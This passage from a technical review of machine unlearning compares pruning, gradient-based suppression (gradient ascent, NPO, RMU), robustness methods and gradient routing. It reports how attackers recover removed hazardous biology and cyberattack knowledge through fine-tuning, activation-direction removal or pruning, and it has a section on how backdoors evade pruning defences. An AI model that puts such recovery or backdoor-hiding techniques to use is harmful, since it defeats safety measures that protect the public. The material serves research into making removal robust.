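In some models, removing MLP neurons targeted code ability much more selectively than removing attention neurons. In OPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the largest gap between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text was 59.6 points for MLP neurons and 28.4 for attention neurons. In Pythia, a similar model from another developer, the gaps were 46.2 and 46.6. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the difference comes from dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and was used in OPT but not in Pythia. The two models also differ in other ways, so this would need a direct test.

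To remove an MLP neuron, they zero its incoming weights, outgoing weights and incoming bias, so it should stay dead in ordinary fine-tuning.

Pochinkov and Schoots expect pruning to be more likely to remove a behaviour than to hide it. They did not retrain the pruned models to test this, because of the cost. Cost is a weaker reason not to test their smallest models, which have only about 125 million parameters, and retraining those would have been informative.

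### Cutting and training together

Newer methods often train the model before or after the cut, which makes it harder to tell how much of the forgetting comes from the cut itself. Tai and colleagues delete half of the channels in each layer of an image classifier. Because each weight connects two channels, this leaves about a quarter of the parameters (2.80 million of 11.17 million). They train the classifier to do badly on the forget set both before and after the deletion.

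The method was tested by having a classifier forget a random half of its training images, called the forget set. For comparison, a classifier trained without those images and then pruned had an error rate of 7.60% on them. Ordinary pruning, with no attempt to forget, gave 6.06%, a gap of 1.54 percentage points. Training against the forget set before pruning narrowed the gap to 0.93 points. Also using the forget set to choose which channels to delete narrowed it to 0.80, and adding training against the set after pruning narrowed it to 0.16. The choice of channels therefore accounted for less than a tenth of the improvement.

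When Tai and colleagues removed a whole class of images, their method gave a 100% error rate on that class, but so did ordinary pruning, probably because the training around the cut used only the remaining classes. The error rate is therefore not evidence that the deleted channels had held the knowledge of the class.

Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues reset neurons instead of deleting them. They choose neurons that hold 30% of an image classifier's parameters, give those parameters new random values and train only them on the retain set. The other 70% keep their values from the original training, which included the forgotten images. In their experiment, accuracy on 5,000 forgotten images fell from 100% to 85.8%, compared with 86.3% for a classifier that had never seen them. Resetting and retraining took three minutes, and training the comparison classifier took less than five.

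They also tried choosing neurons by the ratio of forget-set to retain-set importance, much like Pochinkov and Schoots's score. This left accuracy on the forgotten images at about 90%. They suggest this is because the ratio can be high for neurons that matter little to either set. A developer who prunes by ratio may therefore remove many neurons without removing much of the capability.

The low-rank edits of Fu and colleagues did little visible damage to the rest of the model. In a Llama model with a billion parameters, accuracy on the five target tasks fell by 20 to 43 percentage points, while perplexity on ordinary text rose from 11.1 to at most 11.2. However, an attacker can exactly cancel the rank-two matrix $BA$ that the developer adds to each edited matrix by adding $-BA$, which has the same rank. If the developer distributes the edit as a separate adapter, the attacker can just leave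 it out. If it is part of the stored weights, the attacker has to find $-BA$ by training, and the only way to know how long that takes is to try it.

The table summarises which of these methods leave parameters that can grow back.

| Work | Treatment | Can the removed places train again? | Relearning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lo and colleagues | Neurons zeroed | Unclear | Yes, but without a never-trained control |
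| Pochinkov and Schoots | All weights of chosen neurons zeroed | Not in ordinary fine-tuning | No |
| Deng and colleagues | Scattered weights zeroed | Yes, from the first update | Not in the main experiments |
| Tai and colleagues | Channels deleted | No | Not in the main experiments |
| Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues | Neurons reset | Yes, and the method itself trains them | Not in the main experiments |
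| Fu and colleagues | Low-rank change added | Yes, no parameters are missing | Not in the main experiments |

Only one study retrained its models to see whether the capability returned, and it lacked the control needed to interpret the result. The other studies mostly measured how the models behaved before any attempt to restore the capability.

### What the cut leaves behind

A capability can fail completely even when most of the parts it depends on are intact. If a task takes ten sequential steps, removing the neurons for one step makes every answer wrong. The model then performs as badly as if all ten steps were gone, but fine-tuning has to repair only one. A developer who stops pruning as soon as the model fails at the task is likely to leave a lot of useful structure in place.

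Removing all ten steps is difficult if the capability is spread over many neurons. Fu and colleagues give some indirect evidence that capabilities are spread out. They used eight existing methods to find the ten most important components for each task, then added noise to those components. On a task of working out which person a sentence refers to, the noise raised perplexity on ordinary text from 11.1 to between 20 and 210, while accuracy fell less than with the low-rank edit. But noise is a crude way to disable a component, so the comparison doesn't rule out that the capability had a main location.

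Many neurons also serve several capabilities, so a developer who wants to remove only one capability has to leave those neurons in place. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, describe two neurons in a small Gemma model that responded strongly to programming keywords and symbols but also to numbers. Pruning them to remove programming could harm arithmetic. This example covers only two neurons, but Deng and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. They tried to remove ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion and identified about 208,000 weights that responded to at least one kind. Of these, 1,348 responded to at least six.

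Sparing those shared weights, less than 1% of the total, raised a score for how well images match their prompts from 28.3 to 29.5, compared with 31.4 for the original model. A classifier still recognised the removed objects in only 1.9% of the images, compared with 1.6% when the shared weights were removed too. By this measure, sparing them barely weakened the removal, but an attacker could build on them. In a separate test, an attack with full access to the model still succeeded 61.7% of the time, even though the method was the most robust of the six tested.

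Li and colleagues leave all the weights unchanged to avoid pruning shared neurons. One of their methods records the usual range of activations when a model works on the unwanted skill, and replaces the answer with an error message when new activations fall in that range. For most skills they tested, performance fell by over 80% on the unwanted skill and by less than 10% on other tasks. As with a mask, anyone who has the file can run the model without the check.

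The remaining parts can also compensate before any further training. Pochinkov and Schoots recalculate their scores after each step partly because removing one component often causes a backup to take over. McGrath and colleagues named this self-repair the hydra effect in 2023. Suppose a task needs a total signal of 6. An early component supplies 4, and a later one supplies half of whatever is still missing, so it adds 1 and the total is 5. If the developer removes the early component, the later one adds 3 instead of 1, so the total falls by 2 rather than 4.

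A backup of this kind contributes little while the main component is there, so scores calculated once on the intact model tend to rank it too low. Recalculating the scores after each cut helps, but in Pochinkov and Schoots's experiments it worked only slightly better than pruning everything in one step. Fine-tuning can strengthen a backup that survives, even if every neuron the developer removed stays inactive.

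### Pruned backdoors

Security researchers have met a similar problem with backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model, and it appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. The developer usually doesn't know the trigger, so there is no forget set. Developers commonly prune neurons that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, assuming that the backdoor uses them. An attacker who expects this can train the backdoor into neurons that ordinary inputs also need, so the developer can't prune them without damaging the model.

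A backdoor that a defence has apparently removed can also return when someone fine-tunes the model on a few examples that contain the trigger. This is consistent with the defence having broken the path from the trigger to the behaviour but left much of it in place. But a simple trigger is easy to teach to a clean model as well, so this evidence also needs a control model that was never trained on the backdoor.

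## Suppressing a capability by further training, and attempts to make the suppression last

A developer can also leave every neuron in place and train the model until it does badly on the forget set. Most unlearning methods for language models work this way. The developer doesn't have to locate the capability, and can adjust neurons that serve several capabilities instead of removing them. However, the training only has to change the model's outputs, which can change a great deal while most of the knowledge stays in the weights.

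### Three training objectives

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss, so each update makes the forget text less likely. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x)\right],$$

where $D_f$ is the forget set and $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $x$. This objective has no natural stopping point. If the model gives the actual next token a probability of $p$, the derivative for that token's logit has size $1 - p$, both in ordinary training and in gradient ascent. In ordinary training, $p$ rises towards 1 and the updates fade. In gradient ascent, $p$ falls towards 0 and the updates approach full strength, however unlikely the token already is. If this goes on for too long, the model stops producing coherent text. Developers therefore usually add the ordinary loss on the retain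 set, multiplied by a constant, to pull in the other direction. Researchers call this combination gradient difference.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the updates as a text becomes less likely. Its objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\beta$ is a positive constant and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. If $r$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta(x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$, the gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This factor is 1 at the start. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and each token of a 100-token text has become 20% less likely. The factor is then 0.19, and at 40% it is 0.01, so the updates for that text have almost stopped.

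Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's activations instead of its output probabilities. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f} \sum_{t \in x} \|h(t) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r} \sum_{t \in x} \|h(t) - h_0(t)\|^2,$$

where $D_r$ is the retain set, $h(t)$ is the vector at token $t$ in a chosen layer, $h_0(t)$ is the same vector in the original model, $u$ is a fixed random vector, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. On forget text, later layers receive roughly the same meaningless vector at every token. On retain text, they receive almost what they did before.

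Gradient ascent does not reverse the original training, because it uses the gradient at the model's current weights. Undoing an old update requires the gradient at the weights the model had at that time, as in Mu and Klabjan's rewinding method. Shankar and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent starts a new path through the space of weights and leaves the model's internal representations largely intact. Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as attempts to remove knowledge and RMU as an attempt to suppress it, but this difference in aim has mattered less in recovery tests than one might expect.

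### How a small change can hide a thousand facts

A toy model shows why suppression is easy to reverse. Suppose a model stores 1,000 facts, each in its own weight $k_i$, and every answer also passes through one shared weight $s$. The strength of answer $i$ is $s \times k_i$, and all the weights start at 1. If training lowers the sum of the 1,000 answers, the derivative of that sum is 1 with respect to each $k_i$ but 1,000 with respect to $s$, because $s$ affects every answer. With a step size of 0.001, one update moves $s$ from 1 to 0 and each $k_i$ from 1 to 0.999. All the answers now have a strength of 0, although each $k_i$ keeps 99.9% of its original value.

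An attacker then trains ten of the answers back towards 1, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. The derivative of the loss with respect to $s$ is 10 × (−1) × 0.999 = −9.99, so $s$ rises to 0.999. All 1,000 answers return to a strength of 0.998, including the 990 that the attacker did not supply. The shared weight regrows, as a neuron's zeroed outgoing weights do, because the factor it multiplies is still there.

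Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found something close to a single switch of this kind in a language model. They tested the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B on 1,273 questions about hazardous biology from a benchmark called WMDP. They compared RMU and NPO, which aim to remove knowledge, with DPO, which here only trained the model to refuse such questions. The original model scored 64.4%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four possible answers.

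| WMDP biology accuracy | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| After unlearning or refusal training | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| One direction per block removed from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Small set of weights zeroed | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuned on 10 retain examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuned on 5 forget examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

For the second row, they compared the activations of the original and altered models on hazardous questions, and took the average difference in each transformer block as the direction to remove. Removing it restored the RMU model's full score without changing any weights, so the knowledge must still have been there. For the third row, they zeroed between 0.9% and 2.4% of the weights. In these models, pruning brought the capability back because the pruned weights had helped suppress it.

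Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set restored most of the lost accuracy and lowered general-knowledge scores by less than two percentage points. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered fully. The retain set consists of general biology, so the examples share a broad subject with the questions, although Łucki and colleagues call them unrelated. But ten passages of ordinary biology can't teach the answers to hundreds of questions about hazardous biology.

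Shengyuan Hu and colleagues also reported in 2024 that fine-tuning can reverse unlearning. Researchers call recovery through harmless data "benign relearning". NPO resisted all four attacks in the table better than RMU did, but only partly. Against the ten retain examples, the score stayed 12 points below the original with NPO and 3 points below with RMU.

### Retraining on part of the facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use a strict definition of removal, under which the distribution of weights after unlearning must be the same as it would be if the correct answer to a question were different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and a model that has lost this date should have the same distribution of weights as if the year had been 1949. Formally, the mutual information $I(U(\theta); Y)$ between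 the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ and the answer $Y$ must be zero.

Nobody can compute how much information about the unlearned facts remains in a large model's weights, so researchers estimate it by testing the model on facts withheld from fine-tuning. They choose facts that give little information about each other, divide them at random into a set $T$ and a set $V$, unlearn both, fine-tune the model on $T$ and test it on $V$.

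They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The facts to be unlearned came from a set of dates of twentieth-century events, a filtered version of WMDP, or groups of school and university subjects. $T$ had 628 questions and $V$ had 157. The unlearning used plain text, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed just by disabling one format. They set each method's strength so that performance on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

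They measure the result as

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}.$$

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three kinds of facts from pretraining, though guessing alone gives a rate well above zero. If the original model scores 68%, a model that scores 25% by guessing has a recovery rate of 37%. A rate of 88% then means an accuracy of 60%, so the model has regained about 81% of the original's margin over guessing. The forgotten dates still came back when RMU was made so strong that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%.

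Deeb and Roger also used fine-tuning to teach the model invented birthdays, then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. A control that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same attack, so those two methods may have removed nearly all of the information. Fine-tuning may store facts more superficially than pretraining does. Tests on invented facts can therefore make a method look more robust than it would be on real knowledge.

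A failed attack does not prove that the facts are gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, restoring the facts in $T$ might not restore those in $V$. As a partial test of this, Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide some of the birthdays and keep others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and the attack brought it back to 83%, so the attack can work even when the hiding is quite specific.

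These 2024 results are for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but the basic methods have not become more robust since. In a 2026 test with the same design, a Llama model unlearned with RMU went from 28.7% back to 54.6% on questions about cyberattacks; it had scored 57.6% before unlearning. Newer methods mostly still train against the forget set and try to control how the weights or activations change.

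### Recovery from the retain set alone

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers small enough that they could also train an exact control, a model that never saw the removed data. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and then made it unlearn 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. They chose unusual pictures because a classifier recognises typical ones whether or not they were in its training data. The control, retrained without the 500 pictures, classified about half of them correctly.

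Several unlearning methods brought the original model down to about the same level. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on only the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% for three of the methods, including one that works on internal activations in a similar way to RMU. The control stayed at about 50%, so the models were not learning to classify the forgotten pictures from the retained ones. Fine-tuning on retained pictures restored more accuracy than fine-tuning on new pictures of the same kinds, which suggests that repeating the old training data moves the weights back towards their earlier values. A developer who routinely continues training on the original data could therefore restore a forgotten set by accident.

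Two properties of the weights predicted which models would resist. The first is the L2 distance between the original weights $\theta_0$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_u$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The least resistant methods had barely moved the weights. The second is linear mode connectivity, which the lottery-ticket researchers used to test whether two networks lie in the same basin. Siddiqui and colleagues measured accuracy at the mixtures $(1-a)\theta_0 + a\theta_u$ for values of $a$ between 0 and 1. Accuracy collapsed partway between the original and the control but not between the original and a fragile unlearned model, so fine-tuning could return the fragile model to the original without crossing a region of high loss.

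Small changes to the weights may also explain why rounding can undo unlearning. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that storing an unlearned language model at lower precision can bring back the unlearned knowledge. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.500 to 0.503 and the software rounds it to two decimal places, the weight is 0.50 again. Siddiqui and colleagues did not see this in their classifiers, and suspect that the changes to each weight are much smaller in very large models.

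### Moving the weights further away

If distance predicts resistance, a developer could increase the distance on purpose. Siddiqui and colleagues tried two main ways of doing this. The first, weight distortion, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then fine-tunes the model on the retain set. In a network with about 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the model about $0.02 \times \sqrt{11{,}000{,}000} \approx 66$ from the original. The second adds a term to the training loss that rewards distance from the original.

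This table compares weight distortion with simple fine-tuning on the retain set with extra weight decay. The attack again used only the retain set.

| Method and passes of unlearning | Forgotten pictures, before attack | Forgotten pictures, after attack | Test pictures, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, 1 pass | 100% | 100% | 93.7% |
| Weight decay, 100 passes | 41.8% | 66.1% | 92.8% |
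| Weight distortion, 1 pass | 43.5% | 61.1% | 90.1% |
| Weight distortion, 100 passes | 45.8% | 58.6% | 89.6% |

A single pass of unlearning with weight distortion stopped most of the recovery, although accuracy on the forgotten pictures still ended somewhat above the control's. It also lowered accuracy on new pictures by about four percentage points. Siddiqui and colleagues found this trade-off throughout, with the most resistant methods doing worst on the test set. In most of their experiments they unlearned for 100 passes, which took about 2.5 hours, while training the original model took about 3. With so little time saved, a developer might as well retrain without the forget set, so the one-pass result is more useful.

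They also tried attacks that added 10 or 100 of the forgotten pictures to the retain set, and their methods still did better than the earlier ones. But the method that rewards distance became vulnerable when they reused the smaller network's settings in a ResNet-34, which has about twice as many parameters. They did not test language models.

The distance the weights move is only an indirect sign of removal. Reordering the neurons in every layer moves the weights a long way without changing what the network computes, and it would probably also create a barrier between the two models. The reordered model would have lost nothing and would relearn exactly as fast as before. Distance is more informative when it comes from noise, because noise destroys some of the learned values.

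*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* describes a related method that gradually resets the weights by repeatedly blending them with random starting values. If each round replaces 1% of every weight's value, and other updates don't restore it, 37% of the old value remains after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. A developer can choose how much to reset the weights, from adding light noise to starting again, but the more they reset, the more they lose of the capabilities they want to keep.

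### Flat regions and simulated attacks

Chongyu Fan and colleagues proposed sharpness-aware unlearning in 2025. Ordinary unlearning only looks for weights at which the model does badly on the forget set. Sharpness-aware unlearning requires the model to do badly at all nearby weights too:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho}\; \mathcal{L}_f(\theta + \delta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the unlearning loss, $\delta$ is a change to the weights and $\rho$ is the largest change it considers. In practice, each update takes a step in the direction that would most help an attacker, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the weights from before the step.

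In the toy model with 1,000 facts, the derivative for each fact's own weight $k_i$ contains $s$ as a factor, so these weights stop changing once $s$ reaches zero. If the method instead computes the gradient at $s = 0.1$, the derivative is no longer zero and the $k_i$ keep shrinking, which can start to erase the facts instead of only hiding them. But the protection only covers changes up to size $\rho$, and an attacker can exceed that by training for longer.

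*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* added sharpness-aware training to several unlearning methods, then tested them by retraining the models on some of the unlearned facts. Recovery fell slightly in some cases, but the gains were inconsistent and often came with worse general performance.

Other methods are designed to make fine-tuning difficult. RepNoise adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a RepNoise model using a wider search over learning rates and training lengths, and reached about the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned the original model. TAR trains an unlearned model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Its inventors found that it is vulnerable to attackers who train only a small set of added parameters, and Siddiqui and colleagues found that it gave no extra protection in their image classifiers.

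### Unlearning along minor components

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for the fragility based on activations, the vectors inside a model. These vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, and principal component analysis finds these directions and orders them by variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few dominant components account for most of the variation on forget text, and many minor components account for the rest.

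The researchers compared the activations before unlearning, after gradient ascent and after a relearning attack. Unlearning had mostly changed the dominant components, and the attack often reversed over 90% of that change. The changes along minor components were smaller but lasted better. A simplified analysis, which treats the network as linear in its weights, predicts that after $T_r$ steps of relearning, the attack has reversed a share of about

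$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r}$$

of the change along component $k$, where $\sigma_k^2$ is the component's variance and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $c\sigma_k^2$ is 0.5 for a dominant component and 0.005 for a minor one. After five steps, the attack has reversed 92% of the first change and 2% of the second. It needs 500 steps to reverse 92% of the second.

The reason is similar to the one in the toy model. Dominant components are common to many examples, so updates from different examples add up, both when the developer unlearns and when the attacker relearns. Minor components tend to be specific to a few examples. The proposed method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore subtracts the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so the loss acts mainly on the minor ones.

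The table shows accuracy on withheld facts before and after retraining on the other 80%. MLP Breaking makes the MLPs' outputs on forget text as different as possible from the original outputs. CIR, which Sondej and Yang introduced in 2025, removes the dominant components from each gradient before the update.

| Method | Cyberattacks | Hazardous biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
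| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| RMU and MCU | 28.8% → 53.9% | 28.0% → 48.7% | 30.8% → 54.9% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking and MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 29.0% → 49.5% |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

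The results in the last row are much better than those from 2024. The attacker regained about a fifth of the original model's above-chance accuracy on questions about cyberattacks, and almost none of it on biology questions. General knowledge scores fell only slightly, from 65.1% to between 63.8% and 64.7%.

Most of the improvement came from CIR, though. Adding MCU to MLP Breaking lowered the accuracy after the attack by only one to four points, while adding CIR lowered it by 12 to 29. Adding MCU on top of CIR lowered it by another three to nine. Both methods avoid the dominant components, so these results still support the explanation, but they suggest that filtering the gradients works better than changing the loss. The paper also reports how much accuracy rose during the attack, but on cyberattacks this measure makes MCU look better than it is. With CIR alone, the model started at 20.2%,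 which is worse than guessing, so the first few points of its recovery may not reflect any knowledge.

The combination's effectiveness also depends on its settings. On biology, removing 2 components instead of 4 raised the accuracy after the attack from 24.3% to 36.7%. Treating the average activation like any other part of the data, rather than removing it as a separate component, gave 35.4%, which is worse than leaving MCU out.

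According to the formula, a longer attack would eventually reverse the minor changes too. The researchers argue that it might not, because an attacker's gradients along minor components tend to cancel out across a batch. A test with much more training, on all the forgotten material and with a never-trained control, would help settle this. The researchers did not test whether lower numerical precision or jailbreak prompts bring the knowledge back.

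### BLADE and the limits of a small edit

*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) instead prioritizes protecting the rest of the model while it forgets. It freezes the original weights and trains low-rank adapters, which amount to about 0.2% of the parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model. Training alternates three quick updates that repair performance on the retain set with one slower update that forgets. If the retain loss exceeds a limit, a penalty rises quickly and later falls only a tenth as fast.

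The forgetting loss for each token is

$$\max\left(0,\; \tau \log V - H(p)\right),$$

where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's prediction (a measure of its uncertainty) and $\tau$ is 0.7. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the loss reaches zero when the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among about 3,800 tokens. After that, the token no longer contributes to the gradient, so the training doesn't run away as gradient ascent does.

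BLADE held up well against attackers who can't change the weights. On a small Llama model made to forget fictional authors, two jailbreak prompts succeeded at most 2.6% of the time, compared with up to 26% for RMU. BLADE also resisted paraphrased questions and, in most tests, prompts that a search algorithm had optimised against the model.

It did much worse against fine-tuning. After one pass through the forgotten data, a score that combines forgetting with general performance fell by 69% on average, compared with 61% for PDU, the strongest competing method. This experiment is hard to interpret because the attacker trained on the same facts that the test covered. The experiment also used a single random seed and had no never-trained control.

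BLADE's design is stronger evidence that it removes nothing. It keeps all the old weights, so switching off the adapters restores the original model exactly. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a developer can reverse a mistaken edit. They attribute the weakness to training that stops as soon as the outputs show no trace of the forget data, without a safety margin. BLADE also limits how far the weights can move, which protects the retained capabilities. If resistance to relearning depends on moving the weights far from their original values, as in the experiments of Siddiqui and colleagues, this limit probably also makes the edit easier to undo.

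### What further training can still do well

None of these methods requires a new pretraining run. On a single high-end GPU, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues unlearned 889 news articles from a 7-billion-parameter model in 47 minutes with RMU and 134 minutes with BLADE. A developer can therefore remove something nobody thought of during pretraining, such as the records of a person who asks for deletion years later. Methods that separate or filter the data in advance can't easily handle such a request.

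New unlearning requests also keep arriving, and repeated unlearning can severely damage a model. In a test that unlearned four sets of news articles in succession, BLADE's combined score stayed between 0.52 and 0.55. PDU's score was slightly higher after the first set but fell to 0.02 after the second.

Suppression may be enough if users can only send prompts. Shankar and colleagues consider it sufficient in ordinary conditions for copyright, where the aim is to stop a model from reproducing a text. It is less reliable for hazardous knowledge. Łucki and colleagues found prompt prefixes that raised the RMU model's score on hazardous biology from 29.9% to 53.9%, although they needed access to the model's weights to find these prefixes.

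A company that offers fine-tuning can also test each customer's model on the forget set before making it available, and repeat the unlearning if the capability has returned. A developer who releases the weights can't do this after release. Further training is more useful to them as a first step, after which they can copy the unlearned model's behaviour into a network with fresh weights. If they can still change the pretraining, they can avoid much of the problem, and both SGTM and DETER have resisted relearning better than RMU.

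## Training a capability into parts that can be deleted

Pruning a capability from a finished model requires finding it first, and training has usually spread it over many neurons, some of which also serve other capabilities. A developer who controls pretraining can avoid this search by choosing in advance which neurons will learn the capability, then removing them after training. Gradient routing does this by controlling which examples update which weights. SGTM and GRAM are both forms of gradient routing.

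### Deciding which examples update which weights

In back-propagation, the derivative for any point in the network, such as a neuron's activation, is a sum of contributions from the points it feeds. Gradient routing multiplies each contribution by a factor that can differ from one example to the next. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, define the routed derivative of the loss $L_i$ on example $i$ with respect to a point $a$ as

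$$\frac{\tilde{\partial} L_i}{\tilde{\partial} a} = \sum_{b} \alpha^{i}_{ab}\, \frac{\tilde{\partial} L_i}{\tilde{\partial} b}\, \frac{\partial b}{\partial a},$$

where the sum runs over the points $b$ that $a$ feeds directly. If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary back-propagation. An $\alpha$ of 0 blocks the signal, and a negative one reverses it, so that the example pushes the weights behind that point away from the right answer. Suppose a neuron affects the loss through two later neurons, which contribute 0.5 and 0.2 to its derivative. The derivative is normally 0.7, but it falls to 0.2 if the developer sets the first $\alpha$ to 0.

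Routing changes only the updates, so every neuron still contributes to every prediction. DEMix, an older design that Gururangan and colleagues introduced in 2021, also separates the computation by giving each domain its own MLPs and running only one domain's MLPs at a time.

In an early test, Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed a single token, "California". Whenever the model had to predict this token, only one number in the vector passed between blocks could carry the error signal back through 13 of the 20 blocks. After training, that number was most closely tied to "California", but it was also tied to the unrouted tokens "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", so routing one token had drawn related knowledge to the same place.

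### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues turned gradient routing into a removal method called Expand, Route, Ablate. They tested it on a 28-million-parameter transformer, using 400,000 simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, about a fifth of the total.

1. Expand: add 64 neurons with random weights to the MLP in each of the first five blocks.
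2. Route: train the model from scratch on all the stories. On words typical of the forget set, the new neurons learn normally, while the updates to the original neurons in those blocks shrink or reverse.
3. Ablate: remove the added neurons, then repair the model with a few updates on 64 retained stories.

The strength of the routing depends on how much more common a word is in the forget stories. For "tree", which occurs only in those stories, the factor for the original neurons is −0.75. For "the", it is 1, so nothing changes. For "bird", which is about four times as common in the forget stories as in the others, it is about 0.27.

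After the ablation and repair, the loss on forget stories was 1.91, compared with 1.47 for an ordinary model. Cloud and colleagues then fine-tuned the model for 40 updates on 4, 16 or 64 forget stories. It relearned almost as slowly as a never-trained control, while a model unlearned with RMU recovered in less than one batch. Removing the extra neurons from a version trained without routing made hardly any difference, so the effect came from the routing.

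The method also raised the loss on retained stories from 1.59 to 1.67, and the damage is visible in the sample stories. In one, the characters find a lost toy "under a big, and the boy was very happy", apparently because the model could no longer produce the word "tree". Negative factors train the original neurons against such words, much as gradient ascent does, so some of the forgetting could be mere suppression. Preliminary measurements count against this, because the ablated model did worse than the never-trained control on the unrouted words in forget stories and better on the routed ones.

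Cloud and colleagues write of deleting the added neurons. Turner, who supervised the work, speaks in a talk also titled *Gradient Routing* of knocking them away at inference time, which would be masking. They evidently treat the two as the same, which is correct for the model's outputs but not for its later training. In a larger experiment, Cloud and colleagues left the ablated neurons in place and had to block the gradients to them while repairing the model, which would have been unnecessary if the neurons had been deleted.

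In the larger experiment, Cloud and colleagues used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "vaccine" and "DNA", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight blocks. Ablating these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it damaged the model generally. After 32 updates on web text and 20 on virology, the virology loss was still 0.18 above its original value, while the web loss was 0.03 above. Cloud and colleagues take this difference as evidence of robust removal, but the comparison is uneven. The web updates used about 4 million tokens, while the virology updates repeated the same two documents, and there was no control model that had never been trained on virology.

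### Why unlabelled examples end up in the same place

A developer who can identify the forget data in order to route it could instead leave it out of training, but routing has an advantage when the labels are incomplete. If a filter misses some examples, the whole network learns the capability from them. Under gradient routing, much of that learning may still happen in the reserved neurons, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They hypothesise that the labelled examples create useful features in the reserved neurons, that these features then help to predict similar unlabelled examples, and that the error signals from those examples strengthen the same features.

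A toy model shows how this could work. A reserved neuron and an ordinary neuron both have an input of 1, and their outputs add up to the prediction, which should be 1. All their incoming and outgoing weights start at 0.1. Half of the examples are labelled and update only the reserved neuron, while the other half update both, so the reserved neuron gets twice as many updates. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight of the same neuron, so a neuron that is ahead grows faster. With a small step size, the reserved neuron supplies about 90% of the prediction by the time the error disappears, and the ordinary neuron supplies the rest. If the weights start at 0.01, the reserved neuron supplies 99%.

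If a filter discarded the labelled half, the ordinary neuron would learn the whole prediction from the remaining examples. DEMix would have the same problem because it treats unlabelled forget examples as retained data. It doesn't run the forget MLPs on them, so those MLPs can't reduce the error that the other MLPs learn from.

In the experiment with children's stories, absorption gave routing only a modest advantage over filtering. When Cloud and colleagues labelled 60% of the forget stories, the loss after relearning was 1.53 ± 0.02 with routing and 1.49 ± 0.02 with filtering. The evidence from SGTM is stronger.

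### SGTM's three kinds of batch

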